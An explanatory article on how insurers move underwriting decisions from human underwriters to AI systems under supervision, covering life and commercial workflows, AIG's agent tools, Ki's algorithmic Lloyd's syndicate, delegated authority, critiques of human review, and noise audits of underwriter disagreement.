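# AI underwriting under human oversight: moving insurance decisions from people to supervised systems

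## What underwriters decide and how much of it is automated

In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to cover an applicant, on what terms and at what price. The word comes from the marine insurance market of seventeenth-century London, where merchants willing to carry part of a voyage's risk signed their names under a description of the voyage. Underwriters today work mostly from forms, databases and reports. They try to accept risks at a price that will pay for the claims, and to turn away or charge more for those that would cost too much.

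Underwriting exists because applicants know things about themselves that the insurer does not. If an insurer charges roofers what it charges bookkeepers, it will attract roofers and lose bookkeepers to other insurers. Insurers call this adverse selection, the tendency of worse risks to seek or keep cover where the insurer underprices them or asks too few questions. Every question on an application form is there partly to prevent this, but it also takes time and drives away some customers. Software can reduce that time by collecting in seconds evidence that once took weeks, and insurers have for some years let it decide certain cases outright. Insurers, regulators and researchers now disagree about how much further automation should go, and about what people should do once they no longer make each decision.

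### From submission to policy

In a typical case, invented here for illustration, a bakery with twelve employees wants to insure its building, its equipment and its liability to customers. A broker sends in an application form, a list of equipment and a record of past claims. An underwriter or an assistant first checks that the submission is complete, since nobody can price a building without knowing its value. Chasing brokers for missing items takes a good deal of the working day. The next step is to check eligibility, which means whether the insurer covers bakeries at all, in that state and in a building of that age. Many submissions get no further than this check.

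If the applicant passes, the underwriter classifies the risk. A wholesale plant that fries doughnuts through the night belongs in a different class from a shop that sells bread over the counter, because fire is a bigger danger there. The underwriter then sets the terms, and might raise the deductible (the part of each loss that the customer bears) or require a fire-suppression system over the fryer. The price starts from a rate table. At 40 cents per $100 of insured value, a building insured for $800,000 costs $3,200 a year to insure, or $3,520 if the underwriter adds 10% for old wiring. The last step is binding, when the insurer becomes liable for losses. The underwriting decision is whether to accept, decline or refer the applicant and, if accepting, what risk class, terms and price to set.

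A life insurance application goes through the same stages, but different ones matter most. Suppose a 38-year-old non-smoker asks for $500,000 of cover for twenty years. Once she has completed the form and consented to a search of her records, the insurer checks whether she qualifies for accelerated underwriting, which waives medical exams and fluid tests for applicants whom data and rules identify as favourable risks. Her age and the sum would qualify at most companies. Klein and Li (2023) surveyed 24 US life insurers for the *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* and found that the most common limits were ages 18 to 60 and sums of $100,000 to $1 million.

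The insurer then pulls her prescription history, her driving record and any coded information from her earlier applications held by MIB, an exchange that life insurers share. It uses these records to decide whether to waive the tests and which risk class to give her. Half of the insurers that Klein and Li surveyed used a single algorithm for both decisions. If her prescriptions include insulin, for example, she leaves the quick route and an underwriter asks for blood tests or her doctor's records.

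Her class almost entirely determines her premium. A life insurer sets a premium for each combination of age, term and class, with classes running from "best preferred" down to several substandard grades. On a policy with level premiums, the insurer cannot charge more later, so a class that is too favourable costs it money for twenty years, whereas the bakery's insurer can reconsider at the first renewal.

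Underwriting is easily confused with rate-setting and claims handling. In rate-setting, actuaries build the table, using the past claims of many bakeries to work out what bakeries in general should pay per $100 of value. In claims handling, an adjuster decides after a loss whether the policy covers it and how much to pay. US state regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), treat the three separately. Their draft questionnaire on insurers' use of AI, in the August 2026 papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), has separate rows for underwriting and eligibility, for ratemaking and for claims. In practice, underwriting and rate-setting overlap. The extra 10% for old wiring is one person's judgement about price, and a model that scores each applicant can do part of the work of both the table and the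 underwriter.

### How insurers control their own underwriters

Each underwriter holds an underwriting authority, a set of written limits on the type of risk, the sum insured and the discount to which they may commit the company. A junior underwriter might have authority to insure shops and offices with up to $2 million of property, at discounts of up to 10%, but not restaurants. In life insurance, the limits usually concern the sum insured and the seriousness of the applicant's medical history. When a case falls outside the limits, the underwriter passes it to a more senior decision-maker in what is called a referral. A very large case may then go to the reinsurer, the company that insures the insurer. Insurers also grant authority by contract, under similar limits, to outside firms called managing general agents.

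Nobody checks an underwriter's decisions beforehand if they fall within that underwriter's authority limits. Senior underwriters or a separate audit team review a sample of finished files afterwards. They check whether the case was within authority, whether the file contains evidence for the class, and whether they would have charged the same premium. Good audits lead to wider limits, while a run of bad ones leads to narrower limits, retraining or a period in which someone else must approve each case. The loss ratio (claims cost divided by premium) is available only much later, and for any one underwriter it depends a lot on luck.

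Insurers therefore have long practice in supervising decisions that managers don't review individually. At the NAIC meeting of August 2026, Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, applied the idea to AI that acts independently, which she compared to a non-human employee in need of supervision. The comparison is useful, but an AI system's errors can affect more policies. A system that misreads the guideline on fryers misprices every bakery that applies, while an underwriter who misreads it misprices only the bakeries they handle. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the same meeting that an error by such a system can trigger others and move through a workflow before anyone can intervene.

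### Rules, models, language models and agents

The oldest kind of automation is the fixed rule, such as one that refers a case to an underwriter if the building is more than fifty years old and the file has no record of rewiring. A rules engine applies hundreds of these rules in sequence. Anyone can trace its result to the rule that produced it, but the rules cover only situations that their writers foresaw.

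A predictive model puts a pattern estimated from past cases in place of the author's judgement. The workhorse in insurance is the generalised linear model. In a common version, the logarithm of the expected number of claims is a weighted sum of the applicant's characteristics:

ln(expected claims) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's describe the applicant, and the b's are weights that the insurer fits to past claims. Because of the logarithm, each characteristic multiplies expected claims. A weight of 0.18 on "has a deep fryer" raises them by about 20%, whatever the bakery's other characteristics. A life insurer might use a related model to estimate the chance that a blood test would have put an applicant in a worse class, and waive the test when that chance is below a threshold chosen by a person.

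Whether such a model counts as AI depends partly on convention. The NAIC draft classes generalised linear models as machine learning but counts them in a separate column. In the *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025) by Gen Re, a large reinsurer, about two-thirds of the 30 US life insurers use rules engines, predictive models or both.

Generative AI can work with material that older tools handle badly, such as a broker's email, a scanned inspection report or two hundred pages of doctors' notes. In underwriting, it mainly extracts and summarises information. Imsirovic told the NAIC meeting that insurers who use AI in underwriting usually use it to turn unstructured documents into structured data. He also warned that its output can sound confident when it is wrong. Such errors can affect a decision even when the tool doesn't make it. If a summary leaves out a diagnosis, the database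 field stays empty and the rules engine treats the applicant as healthy.

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes a series of steps and uses tools to reach a goal. Given the bakery's submission, an agent could spot the missing claims record, email the broker for it, look up the building in a property database, run the rating software and draft a quote. With the insurer's permission, it could also bind the policy. Rules engines have issued policies without human help for years, but only by following steps that someone set in advance, whereas an agent chooses some of its steps itself.

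### Four levels of handover

The kind of tool an insurer uses does not determine how much of the decision it has automated. An old rules engine can issue policies without anyone reviewing them, and an insurer can restrict the newest language model to filling in forms. Imsirovic made much the same point to the NAIC group, saying that a technology's label does not indicate how much is at stake. A more useful question is who makes the decision, which the table shows for the bakery.

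| Level of handover | What happens to the bakery's application | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides alone | An underwriter reads the file, picks the class and works out the $3,520 | Everything |
| AI recommends and a person decides | The system proposes a class and a price, and an underwriter accepts or changes them | Decide every case, with the system's proposal in view |
| AI decides routine cases and refers the rest | The system binds counter-service bakeries with no past claims, and sends the one with the fryer to an underwriter | Define "routine" and decide the referrals |
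| AI decides and people supervise by limits and samples | The system decides the fryer case too, within its authority | Set limits, review exceptions, check samples, withdraw the authority if need be |

A human-executed decision is one that an underwriter makes, with or without AI help. A human-supervised decision is one that a system makes within limits that people set, monitor and can withdraw. An insurer that automates only routine cases makes both kinds. Insurers use the term "straight-through processing" when an application goes from submission to contract with no person handling it.

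These boundaries are less clear in practice than in a table. An underwriter who has to clear eighty recommendations in a morning, and changes none of them, may not really be making the decisions. Moving from routine cases to nearly all cases is also a bigger step than it looks. Insurers pick routine cases because they are easy, so a good record on them is weak evidence of how a system would handle harder ones.

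### Where each line of business stands

US life insurance has the best figures. Among the 23 insurers that gave Gen Re data for both 2024 and 2025, an average of 59% of applications qualified for an accelerated path by product, sum insured and age, up from the 42% reported in the 2021 survey. Only about 12% of applications were eligible for a fully automated path with no underwriter. Another 47% qualified for an accelerated path that was not fully automated, and the remaining 41% went through traditional underwriting. Eligibility for an accelerated path ranged from 15% of applications at one insurer to 100% at another.

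Not all applications that qualify for the quick route finish on it. Klein and Li found the same 59% eligibility in 2022, in a different sample, but their insurers expected to waive the tests for only 46% of eligible policies. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a quarter of all policies. However, the 12% understates automation across life insurance as a whole, because Gen Re asked companies to leave out simplified and guaranteed issue, which are products with few health questions and an automatic answer.

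Faster underwriting is commercially attractive. The median decision took 7 days on accelerated paths and 22 on traditional ones. Gen Re also found that 86% of approved applications became policies when the process was fully automated, against 63% after full underwriting. Speed may not explain all of that gap, since applicants on the automated path are probably healthier and get better offers. Most of the insurers audit accelerated decisions in some way or plan to.

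For other lines, regulators' surveys mostly count insurers that use AI somewhere in their business, rather than the decisions it makes. In testimony to the New York State Assembly, the NAIC put adoption or planned adoption at about 92% of health insurers, 88% of auto insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers. Hilton (2023) reported the life figure three years ago in *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested*, and noted elsewhere that the auto figure includes companies that only plan to explore the technology.

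InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey* reports that only a minority of the 193 auto insurers that responded used AI for underwriting or rating, and that claims was the most common use. Even where few insurers use AI, a great deal of underwriting can be automated through straight-through processing. For example, a driver who buys cover online often gets a price and a policy within minutes from fixed rules and a rate table, with no underwriter involved.

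The NAIC found that 84% of health insurers use AI or machine learning, but little of that use can be the kind of underwriting the life applicant went through. Since 2014, US federal law has barred health insurers from rejecting individual and small-group applicants, or charging them more, because of their health.

In commercial insurance the evidence is even thinner. Insurers typically tell Imsirovic that they do not use AI for underwriting or that, if they do, they monitor it. He told the NAIC meeting in August 2026 that AI agents were still mostly in early pilots and the deployments he saw were largely low-stakes, such as research assistants and chatbots for common questions. He was relying mainly on conversations, because AM Best has no formal process for collecting data on AI governance. Risk & Insurance's *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business* (2026) reports that about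 20% of the 152 insurers in AM Best's own survey considered themselves at an advanced stage with AI, which fits his account.

Insurance Age's *Cowbell co-founder* reports that Cowbell, which sells cyber and specialty cover, combines AI agents with human underwriters and claims to produce eligible specialty quotes in minutes. This is the company's own account, and the speed of a quote does not show who had the authority to bind the policy.

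European insurers look similar. The EU's insurance supervisor, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), found in 2024 that 50% of non-life and 24% of life insurers used AI somewhere in the business. In a later survey of 347 insurers, EIOPA (2026) found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. About 64% of the uses were back-end tools, such as data extraction from medical reports and assistants for underwriters. The law firm DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that only 84 of the 957 uses involved agents, with wider adoption in underwriting expected in three to five years.

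The newest regulators' figures come from a survey of financial firms of every sort, which the UK's Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). These figures are not specific to underwriting, but they fit what Imsirovic heard from insurers, which is that many firms now have agents and very few have given them the authority to decide.

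## Three views on who should make the decision

Insurers, regulators and researchers disagree about whether more firms should let AI make underwriting decisions. Some want AI to prepare each case and an underwriter to decide. Others would let AI decide within limits while people supervise the results. Critics of both views doubt that a human reviewer's presence alone protects anyone, and want proof that an arrangement works before an insurer relies on it.

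Companies do not always fit into one camp. American International Group (AIG), a large US commercial insurer, insists that its own underwriters remain in charge of the cases they handle, but in 2026 it also agreed to insure a quarter of a broker's specialty portfolio on criteria set in advance. Who should decide may depend on the kind of business, and each camp tends to use examples from the kind that supports its view.

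### The underwriter decides and AI prepares the case

AIG has described its system in more detail than most insurers. Its tool, now called AIG Assist, reads and ranks incoming submissions before an underwriter opens them. AIG built it with Palantir, a data software company, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Carrier Management, a trade magazine, reported from AIG's 2025 investor day that the company could now review every submission from private and non-profit organisations without adding underwriters. This matters commercially because insurers can miss out on business when underwriters don't have time to read every submission.

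In 2026 AIG began building a team of AI agents, each with a narrow job. Peter Zaffino, then AIG's chief executive, explained the design to analysts, as reported in *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution* (Musselwhite, 2026). Suppose a furniture maker wants cover for three factories worth $60 million. Its broker emails a spreadsheet of buildings, two inspection reports and five years of claims.

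An intake agent reads all this and extracts the facts that AIG's systems need, such as each building's address, construction and sprinklers. Another agent compares those facts with AIG's underwriting guidelines and flags that the room where workers spray lacquer has no sprinklers. A pricing agent compares the broker's target premium of $170,000 with AIG's targets for its portfolio, which imply $200,000. A collaboration agent then combines these findings for the underwriter.

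The underwriter may still want to accept $170,000 because the factory manager has promised to install sprinklers by spring. According to Insurance-Canada.ca's *AIG’s GenAI Deployment Sees Outcomes ‘Beyond Expectations’* (2026), AIG also envisions roles for AI at this stage, with knowledge assistants that supply information in real time, adviser agents that draw on historical data, and critic agents that challenge underwriting decisions. Here a critic agent might cite earlier customers who never installed the sprinklers they promised. The underwriter can answer the challenge or change the terms, but still makes the decision.

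AIG uses two pieces of software to coordinate the agents. One is what AIG calls an ontology, a digital map of its underwriting processes and how its data are related. The other is an orchestration layer, which determines when each agent runs, what data the agents share and when a person needs to step in. Zaffino said AIG would be able to monitor each agent and intervene in real time, and that human oversight would remain essential. In May 2026 the multi-agent version was still in beta testing, so AIG's published results come mostly from the simpler tool.

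Those results are good, but limited. Zaffino said the tool had helped one property business at Lexington, AIG's unit for risks that standard insurers tend to avoid, quote 30% more submissions, cut the time to quote by 55% and increase the binding of submissions by about 40%. Insurance Journal's *AIG's Zaffino* (2026) reports that Lexington had already reached 370,000 submissions and aimed to reach 500,000 by 2030. Zaffino said the biggest surprise was being able to process so many without extra staff.

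If the 30% and the 40% are increases in the number of quotes and the number of policies sold, most of the extra business came from answering more brokers. For example, if Lexington used to issue 100 quotes and bind 20 of them, it would now issue 130 and bind 28, so the share of quotes that became policies would have risen only from 20% to 21.5%. Faster or cheaper quotes could explain that small rise.

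None of these figures concerns claims. On AIG's August 2026 earnings call, Zaffino's successor, Eric Andersen, again reported that underwriters with the tool were reviewing more submissions and quoting much faster. He also said, according to The Motley Fool's *AIG (AIG) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), that AIG was deliberately shrinking parts of Lexington's property portfolio because competition had pushed prices too low. Quoting faster is useful to an insurer only when it wants the business at the going price. It will take some years of claims to show whether the tool helps underwriters pick better risks.

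Hiscox, a specialty insurer, leaves the decision to its underwriters. In *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human* (Davis, 2026), Mike Maletsky, the company's vice president of underwriting transformation, said "we're not automating the decision-making" and called an underwriter's yes or no paramount. Hiscox uses AI to remove administrative work and gather more information about each risk. Maletsky compared underwriting five years ago to searching a house with a flashlight, and said AI now floods the whole house with light. He expects AI to help Hiscox take on more business without giving up human judgement.

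Maletsky's main reason is that specialty insurance starts from the premise that no two accounts are identical. Statistics supports him up to a point. A model that learns from past claims needs a lot of them, and actuaries have a traditional standard for how many. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate, an insurer needs about 1,082 of them for a 90% chance that its estimate of their frequency lies within 5% of the truth:

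(1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

An auto insurer collects that many claims quickly, but an insurer of AI data centres may wait decades, and by then the buildings will have changed. Andersen said such projects need construction, marine, cyber and energy cover together, on custom terms. Human underwriters also lack data on these projects, but they can reason from the engineering and from losses at other kinds of plant. A language model can reason this way too, so scarce data are a stronger argument against a purely statistical model than against the newest systems.

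The size of a risk matters as well as its rarity. Across ten thousand bakeries, overcharging one partly makes up for undercharging another, as long as the errors are not all in the same direction. An insurer with $200 million at stake on a single site can't average out its errors this way, and an hour of an expert's time costs almost nothing by comparison.

Defenders of the underwriter also point to knowledge that nobody has written down. An underwriter may know that a certain broker always describes roofs as better than they are, or may have noticed on a visit that the factory manager could not find the sprinkler valve. A system cannot use what is not in the file, but insurers can record more than they used to. AIG now analyses the results of business from individual brokers, which turns some of that knowledge into data that a system could use.

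Accountability would be a reason to leave the decision with an underwriter even if the system were more accurate. An underwriter who accepts the $170,000 can explain the decision to an auditor or an angry broker, and AIG can narrow that underwriter's authority if the explanation is poor.

Critics reply that the underwriter decides on a file that the system has prepared. If the intake agent misses the lacquer room, the guideline agent has nothing to flag, and the underwriter will probably never learn of it. Reading the original documents would catch the error, but the system saves time because underwriters don't read them. In AIG's design, software also helps determine when human oversight is needed, so a flaw in that software could keep a case from an underwriter who might have spotted the problem.

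Andersen said on the August call, according to VectorShift's transcript, that AIG's strategy was to have staff work with more clients rather than to cut staff. If that succeeds, underwriters will have less attention for each client, and at some point their approval will become a formality. AIG also does not seem to regard the present division of labour between underwriters and AI as permanent. According to a summary by Quartr, an investor-research service, AIG said at a 2025 conference that it expected AI to automate more underwriting decisions within five years, especially yes-or-no ones.

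### AI decides within limits and people supervise

People who would go further can point to a part of the Lloyd's of London market where algorithms already decide. At Lloyd's, a large risk is usually shared by several insurers, known as syndicates, each run by a company called a managing agent. A lead underwriter agrees the terms and price with the broker, and other insurers then follow, taking shares, called lines, on the same terms. Insurance Times explains that following spares the other insurers from repeating the lead's work, but that brokers could still spend days emailing and phoning insurers to fill the lines.

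Ki is a syndicate that only follows. It launched in late 2020 in partnership with Google and University College London, according to Lloyd's *Algorithmic underwriting*. James D'Souza, an algorithm engineer at the company, describes its decisions as "entirely automated" in *Differentiating algorithm underwriting from smart follow*. A broker enters the details of a risk on Ki's website and presses a button. Between June and December 2024, answers took an average of 6.02 seconds, with no underwriter intervening.

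Ki's algorithm first estimates how profitable a risk is likely to be, using past data and rules that reflect expert judgement. It then sets the share of the cover Ki will offer by weighing that estimate against Ki's existing portfolio and a set of constraints. For example, if a port terminal wanted $100 million of cover for a premium of $2 million, and a human lead had agreed the terms and taken 15%, the algorithm might offer 6%. Ki would receive $120,000 in premium and could lose as much as $6 million. If Ki already insured a lot of property on the same stretch of coast, the algorithm might offer only 2%.

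Ki adds every line it offers to its portfolio figures, so the next quote takes the earlier ones into account. A human follower who judges one case at a time would struggle to do the same, and D'Souza counts this among the main advantages of automation. Another advantage is lower cost. *Ki collaboration between Brit and Google Cloud*, a Lloyd's account of how the insurer Brit developed the algorithm, reports that the syndicate's planned expenses are well below the market average. D'Souza also expects algorithmic underwriting to beat the market on claims, though that is a forecast by an employee of the company that sells it.

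People are still involved in the process. After the broker has chosen a line and entered it on a marketplace platform, Ki's operations team picks it up for binding, so this is not quite straight-through processing. Underwriters, actuaries and portfolio managers help to build and adjust the algorithm. They also set its constraints, which D'Souza describes as the controls that allow Ki to trust the algorithm with decisions. Ki loosens these constraints on the principle that "credibility drives flexibility", meaning that staff give the algorithm more freedom over the size of the line as they gain confidence in it.

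Ki also relies on lead insurers, guaranteeing brokers a line whenever one of its nominated leads is on the contract. For those risks, the algorithm mostly decides how much to take, while whether Ki takes any share depends in good part on which leads it has nominated. Ki is therefore good evidence that software can size a share in a few seconds, but weaker evidence that software could set the terms for the port, since an underwriter had already set them before Ki received the risk.

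Other insurers have joined the platform. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reports that by April 2026 brokers could use it to obtain lines from six syndicates. The newest partner, Tokio Marine Kiln, offered capacity only in selected classes of business, a limit that people set.

AIG's agreement with McGill and Partners, a specialty insurance broker, applies the idea to a whole portfolio. In March 2026 the companies announced that AIG expected to take 25% of as much as $1.6 billion of the broker's annual premiums, or up to $400 million a year. AIG analysed the broker's existing business in detail and used the analysis to write underwriting criteria that McGill's digital platform can apply in real time. AIG monitors the results through Palantir's software, which provides near-real-time figures on its exposure, committed limits, modelled risk and losses.

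Under this arrangement, AIG makes its main underwriting judgement before it considers any individual client. Its staff decide what kinds of risk qualify and how much to commit, and they can revise these decisions as the figures come in. The two companies say that AI agents will help to manage the capacity, but according to the announcement, acceptance depends on the preset criteria, so the agents may play only a small part in choosing individual risks. McGill's brokers still have to negotiate with a lead underwriter, as Ki's users do.

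### The parallel with delegated authority

Insurers let other firms make underwriting decisions for them long before they used algorithms. Managing general agents, for instance, can commit an insurer to cover risks under an arrangement called delegated authority. Lloyd's calls such a firm a coverholder. A coverholder in Texas might have authority to insure small hotels worth up to $5 million at or above a stated rate, but have to refer anything on the coast to London. The London insurer receives regular figures on premiums and claims and sends auditors to read a sample of files, rather than reviewing each hotel before it is insured. It can also end the contract.

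Lloyd's *Delegated Underwriting Guidance* discusses coverholders and automated following together, and suggests similar duties for managing agents in both cases.

| What the insurer controls | A coverholder | An automated follower |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contract sets the level of authority, pricing and referral triggers | Insurer sets out the model's rules, limits, triggers and assumptions |
| Monitoring | Regular figures on premiums, claims and build-up of risk | Timely view of automated decisions and of the resulting portfolio |
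| Review | Audits, with periodic independent or peer review | Records of data, rules and decisions, with control over model versions |
| Intervention | Referral during the contract, termination and an orderly wind-down | Overrides, a pause function and a way out mid-term |

In both columns the managing agent remains responsible for the results. Lloyd's adds that automated following can involve two delegations, because the insurer depends on the lead for the terms and on whoever runs the model for the decision to join. If the port terminal was badly underpriced, the lead may have misjudged it, or the model may have taken too large a line when its inputs gave reason to doubt the risk. The insurer needs to know which happened, because replacing the lead won't correct a fault in the model.

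The parallel with coverholders is reassuring because insurers already know how to write limits, read monthly figures and withdraw authority, but it is less exact on incentives. A coverholder that writes bad business can lose its reputation and often a share of the profits, and Lloyd's advises managing agents to design profit shares with that in mind. An algorithm has no stake in the outcome, although the company that sells it does. A coverholder's staff may also call London when something looks odd, even where the contract does not require it, whereas an algorithm will flag an odd case only if someone has anticipated it and written a trigger for it.

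Delegation to people has not always been safe either. Lloyd's notes that oversight happens at a distance and that risk rises quickly when relationships, data or discipline weaken. It suggests that newer coverholders gain authority in phases, as they show what they can do.

AI safety researchers give nearly the same advice. The Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities from a 2026 meeting of scientists, companies and government institutes. In its companion report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that people cannot approve every step once agents take long chains of actions. They recommend that people decide at chosen points instead, based on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. People can relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

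On this view, having a person approve every decision also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues cite submissions by the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity to the US government about approval fatigue, in which users who see many requests for confirmation begin to accept them without looking. They also cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users more often let agents proceed without approval, but also interrupt them more often. An underwriter who reads twenty well-chosen cases a day may protect the insurer better than one who approves two hundred without reading them carefully.

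An insurer could apply the principle to the bakery described earlier. At first, an underwriter might approve every quote the system proposes for counter-service shops. After a year of good audits, the system could bind coverage for those shops itself, up to $500,000 of property, while people review a sample of its decisions. Shops with doughnut fryers would come later, if at all. The insurer would move more slowly in life insurance, where it cannot correct a price at renewal.

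The principle leaves open how much evidence is enough. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that governance lags behind the way organisations grant and adjust autonomy. The difficulty is worse in underwriting than in many other uses of agents, because an underpriced liability policy can look profitable for years, whereas a coding agent's faulty program often fails within minutes. An underwriting system might therefore earn wider authority before its mistakes become visible.

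The most serious objection to accepting business automatically is that it may attract worse risks. Lloyd's warns managing agents against "blind follow", passive acceptance of whatever the lead has agreed, and says that portfolios can drift and expose followers to adverse selection. A broker who knows the acceptance criteria has a reason to send risks that only just meet them, including some that human underwriters have refused, and the criteria can't screen for dangers they don't cover.

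Suppose an insurer takes a fixed share of every risk that meets its criteria. Ordinary risks, with a loss ratio of 60%, bring in 90% of the premium, and marginal risks, with a loss ratio of 120%, bring in the rest. The overall loss ratio is 66%, so with expenses at 30% of premium, the insurer makes a profit of 4%. If marginal risks grow to 30% of the premium, the loss ratio rises to 78% and the insurer loses 8%, even though every risk still meets the criteria.

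A fixed share gives some protection, since the broker cannot pass the insurer a larger share of the worst risks. Detailed monitoring gives more, because an insurer that knew which risks were marginal could see the mix of business shifting before the claims arrived. But an aggregated portfolio can hide a failing segment, as Lloyd's also points out, and the insurer would need someone with the time and skill to look for it. This kind of supervision replaces many small judgements with a few large ones, and it fails badly if nobody makes them.

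### A human reviewer is not a safeguard in itself

Everyone discussed so far assumes that a capable person oversees the system. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, questions that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government, and argues that they rest on an untested belief that people can do the job. He reads the experiments as showing that people mostly cannot. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him on one practical reason, that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review.

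Requiring human review can make matters worse if reviewers cannot catch a tool's errors, because the requirement helps justify tools that people would otherwise reject. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided that the score came with written warnings about its limits and did not determine the sentence. This safeguard works only if judges can tell when and how much to discount the score. If they cannot, the score still influences sentences with the court's approval.

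Human review might not reduce an insurer's errors. Suppose a system gets 10% of its decisions wrong and a reviewer checks every decision. The reviewer corrects one in five of the wrong decisions, leaving 8% wrong, but also reverses 3% of the right ones, which adds another 2.7%. The total error rate is then 10.7%, higher than with no review. A good enough reviewer would lower the error rate, but the insurer cannot know whether its reviewer does so without testing.

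Green also argues that oversight rules shift the blame. Suppose a home insurer buys a model that judges roofs from aerial photographs. The model marks some homes for non-renewal, and an underwriter must confirm each one. She reviews 160 a day, so she has three minutes for each. One homeowner replaced his roof last month, after the photograph was taken, but she confirms his non-renewal because the picture shows missing tiles.

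When he complains, the vendor can say that its model only makes recommendations, and the insurer can say that a qualified underwriter reviewed the decision. The underwriter gets the blame, although she did not choose the old photographs or the three minutes. The insurer may retrain her and leave the model as it is, and then the next owner of a new roof will have the same trouble. Here the underwriter's yes or no, which Hiscox equates with accountability, helps the vendor and the insurer avoid accountability, although they have more control than she does.

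Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that it suits the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight the agency plans to rely on. The public could then review the case and approve or reject it. The burden of proof would fall on the agency, so a person whom the system later harms would not have to discover and prove the flaw.

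He writes about government, but notes that his reasoning extends to other settings. In the roof example, the insurer would have to test the model and the underwriter together before the first non-renewal. It could include some homes whose roofs an inspector had recently checked, and count how many of the model's mistakes the underwriter corrected when she had three minutes per home. If she caught few, the insurer would have to give her more time or better photographs, or stop describing her as a safeguard. Someone with no stake in the project, perhaps a board committee or a regulator, would judge the results.

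Consumer advocates have raised related concerns with US insurance regulators. Hilton (2026), in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, reports that at an NAIC working group they warned of gaps in accountability if insurers rely too heavily on automation and lose human expertise. The loss could be slow and hard to notice. Junior underwriters learn on routine cases, and if a system decides all of those, in ten years an insurer may have few people who can judge the hard cases or tell when the system is wrong.

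Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook, a consumer organisation, asked the regulators for well-defined handling of exceptions, with a clear route for returning control to a person when a model meets a case it is known to handle badly. Otherwise consumers face what he called a "nobody's home problem". The man with the new roof might phone the insurer, reach an agent who can see the decision but cannot change it, and never find anyone who can. Ellsworth trusts people more than Green does, but he is asking only for a person who deals with known weak spots and has the power to correct mistakes, rather than a reviewer for every decision.

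Insurers can fairly reply to Green that they are not government agencies. An agency that wrongly refuses a benefit may suffer no loss, and the claimant cannot apply elsewhere. An insurer that underprices roofs loses money, so it has a financial reason to test the model. But while it will eventually see claims from roofs it should have refused, it will never find out that a roof it turned away was good. Market discipline therefore does more to protect insurers from undercharging than to protect customers from wrongful refusal.

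Insurers also cannot fully test an underwriting system before using it, because claims take years to arrive. They can run the system on live cases without acting on its decisions and compare those decisions with underwriters' decisions, but agreement does not show that the system is right. Few insurers test their human underwriters this way. If insurers require proof before using a system but accept people because they have always done the work, they could end up keeping the worse of the two. The strongest part of Green's position is the call for evidence about both systems and people.

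### What the disagreement turns on

Like Green, and unlike Hiscox, the supporters of limits and samples put little faith in a person approving every case. They differ from Green on timing. Ki's staff loosened the controls as confidence grew, while Green would have the institution justify the system before it affects anyone. Much of the rest of the dispute depends on facts.

The choice between these views depends equally on how accurate the systems are and how well reviewers catch their errors. If systems classify and price as well as underwriters do, including on unusual risks such as the lacquer room, then Hiscox spends a good deal on having a person say yes or no and gets mainly accountability in return. If they do so only on routine cases, it makes sense to separate routine cases from difficult ones, and the question becomes where to draw the line. AIG's design relies on an underwriter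 noticing when the prepared file is wrong, and Green's argument is much weaker if underwriters usually do.

Supervision by limits is weakest at detecting errors early. An insurer that can find wrong decisions within weeks can grant an AI system authority sooner than one that must wait for claims. The financial effect also depends partly on early detection, because staff savings appear in the first year's accounts, while the cost of mispricing may not appear until the fifth.

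Fairness and legal responsibility would remain in dispute even if the systems were accurate and profitable. A single model treats similar applicants more consistently than forty underwriters would, but any unfairness to a group affects every applicant in it. Someone then has to decide how much responsibility belongs to the vendor that built the model, the insurer that set its limits and the underwriter who had three minutes to check its output.

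## How AI systems and human underwriters compare on accuracy

Whether a system is accurate enough to make underwriting decisions depends partly on how accurate human underwriters are. Claims emerge too slowly for an insurer to judge any one underwriter's accuracy by them, but it can learn in a day how much its underwriters disagree by giving several of them the same file.

### How much underwriters disagree

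The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this test a noise audit, where noise means unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes audits at two financial services organisations. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 professionals at one organisation and 50 at the other each spent half a day putting a dollar amount on two to four cases. The researchers did not tell participants that they were interested in reliability, so that nobody would confer.

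For each pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between the two amounts by their average. If one underwriter quotes $7,250 and another $12,750, the difference is $5,500, the average is $10,000 and the result is 55%. Executives expected 5% to 10%, but the average across pairs was 48% at one organisation and 60% at the other. People with at least five years in the job disagreed about as much as the rest.

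Kahneman later wrote a book on noise with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. A review of the book, strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), reports that the median difference between underwriters pricing identical policies at one insurance company was 55%. When the three asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%.

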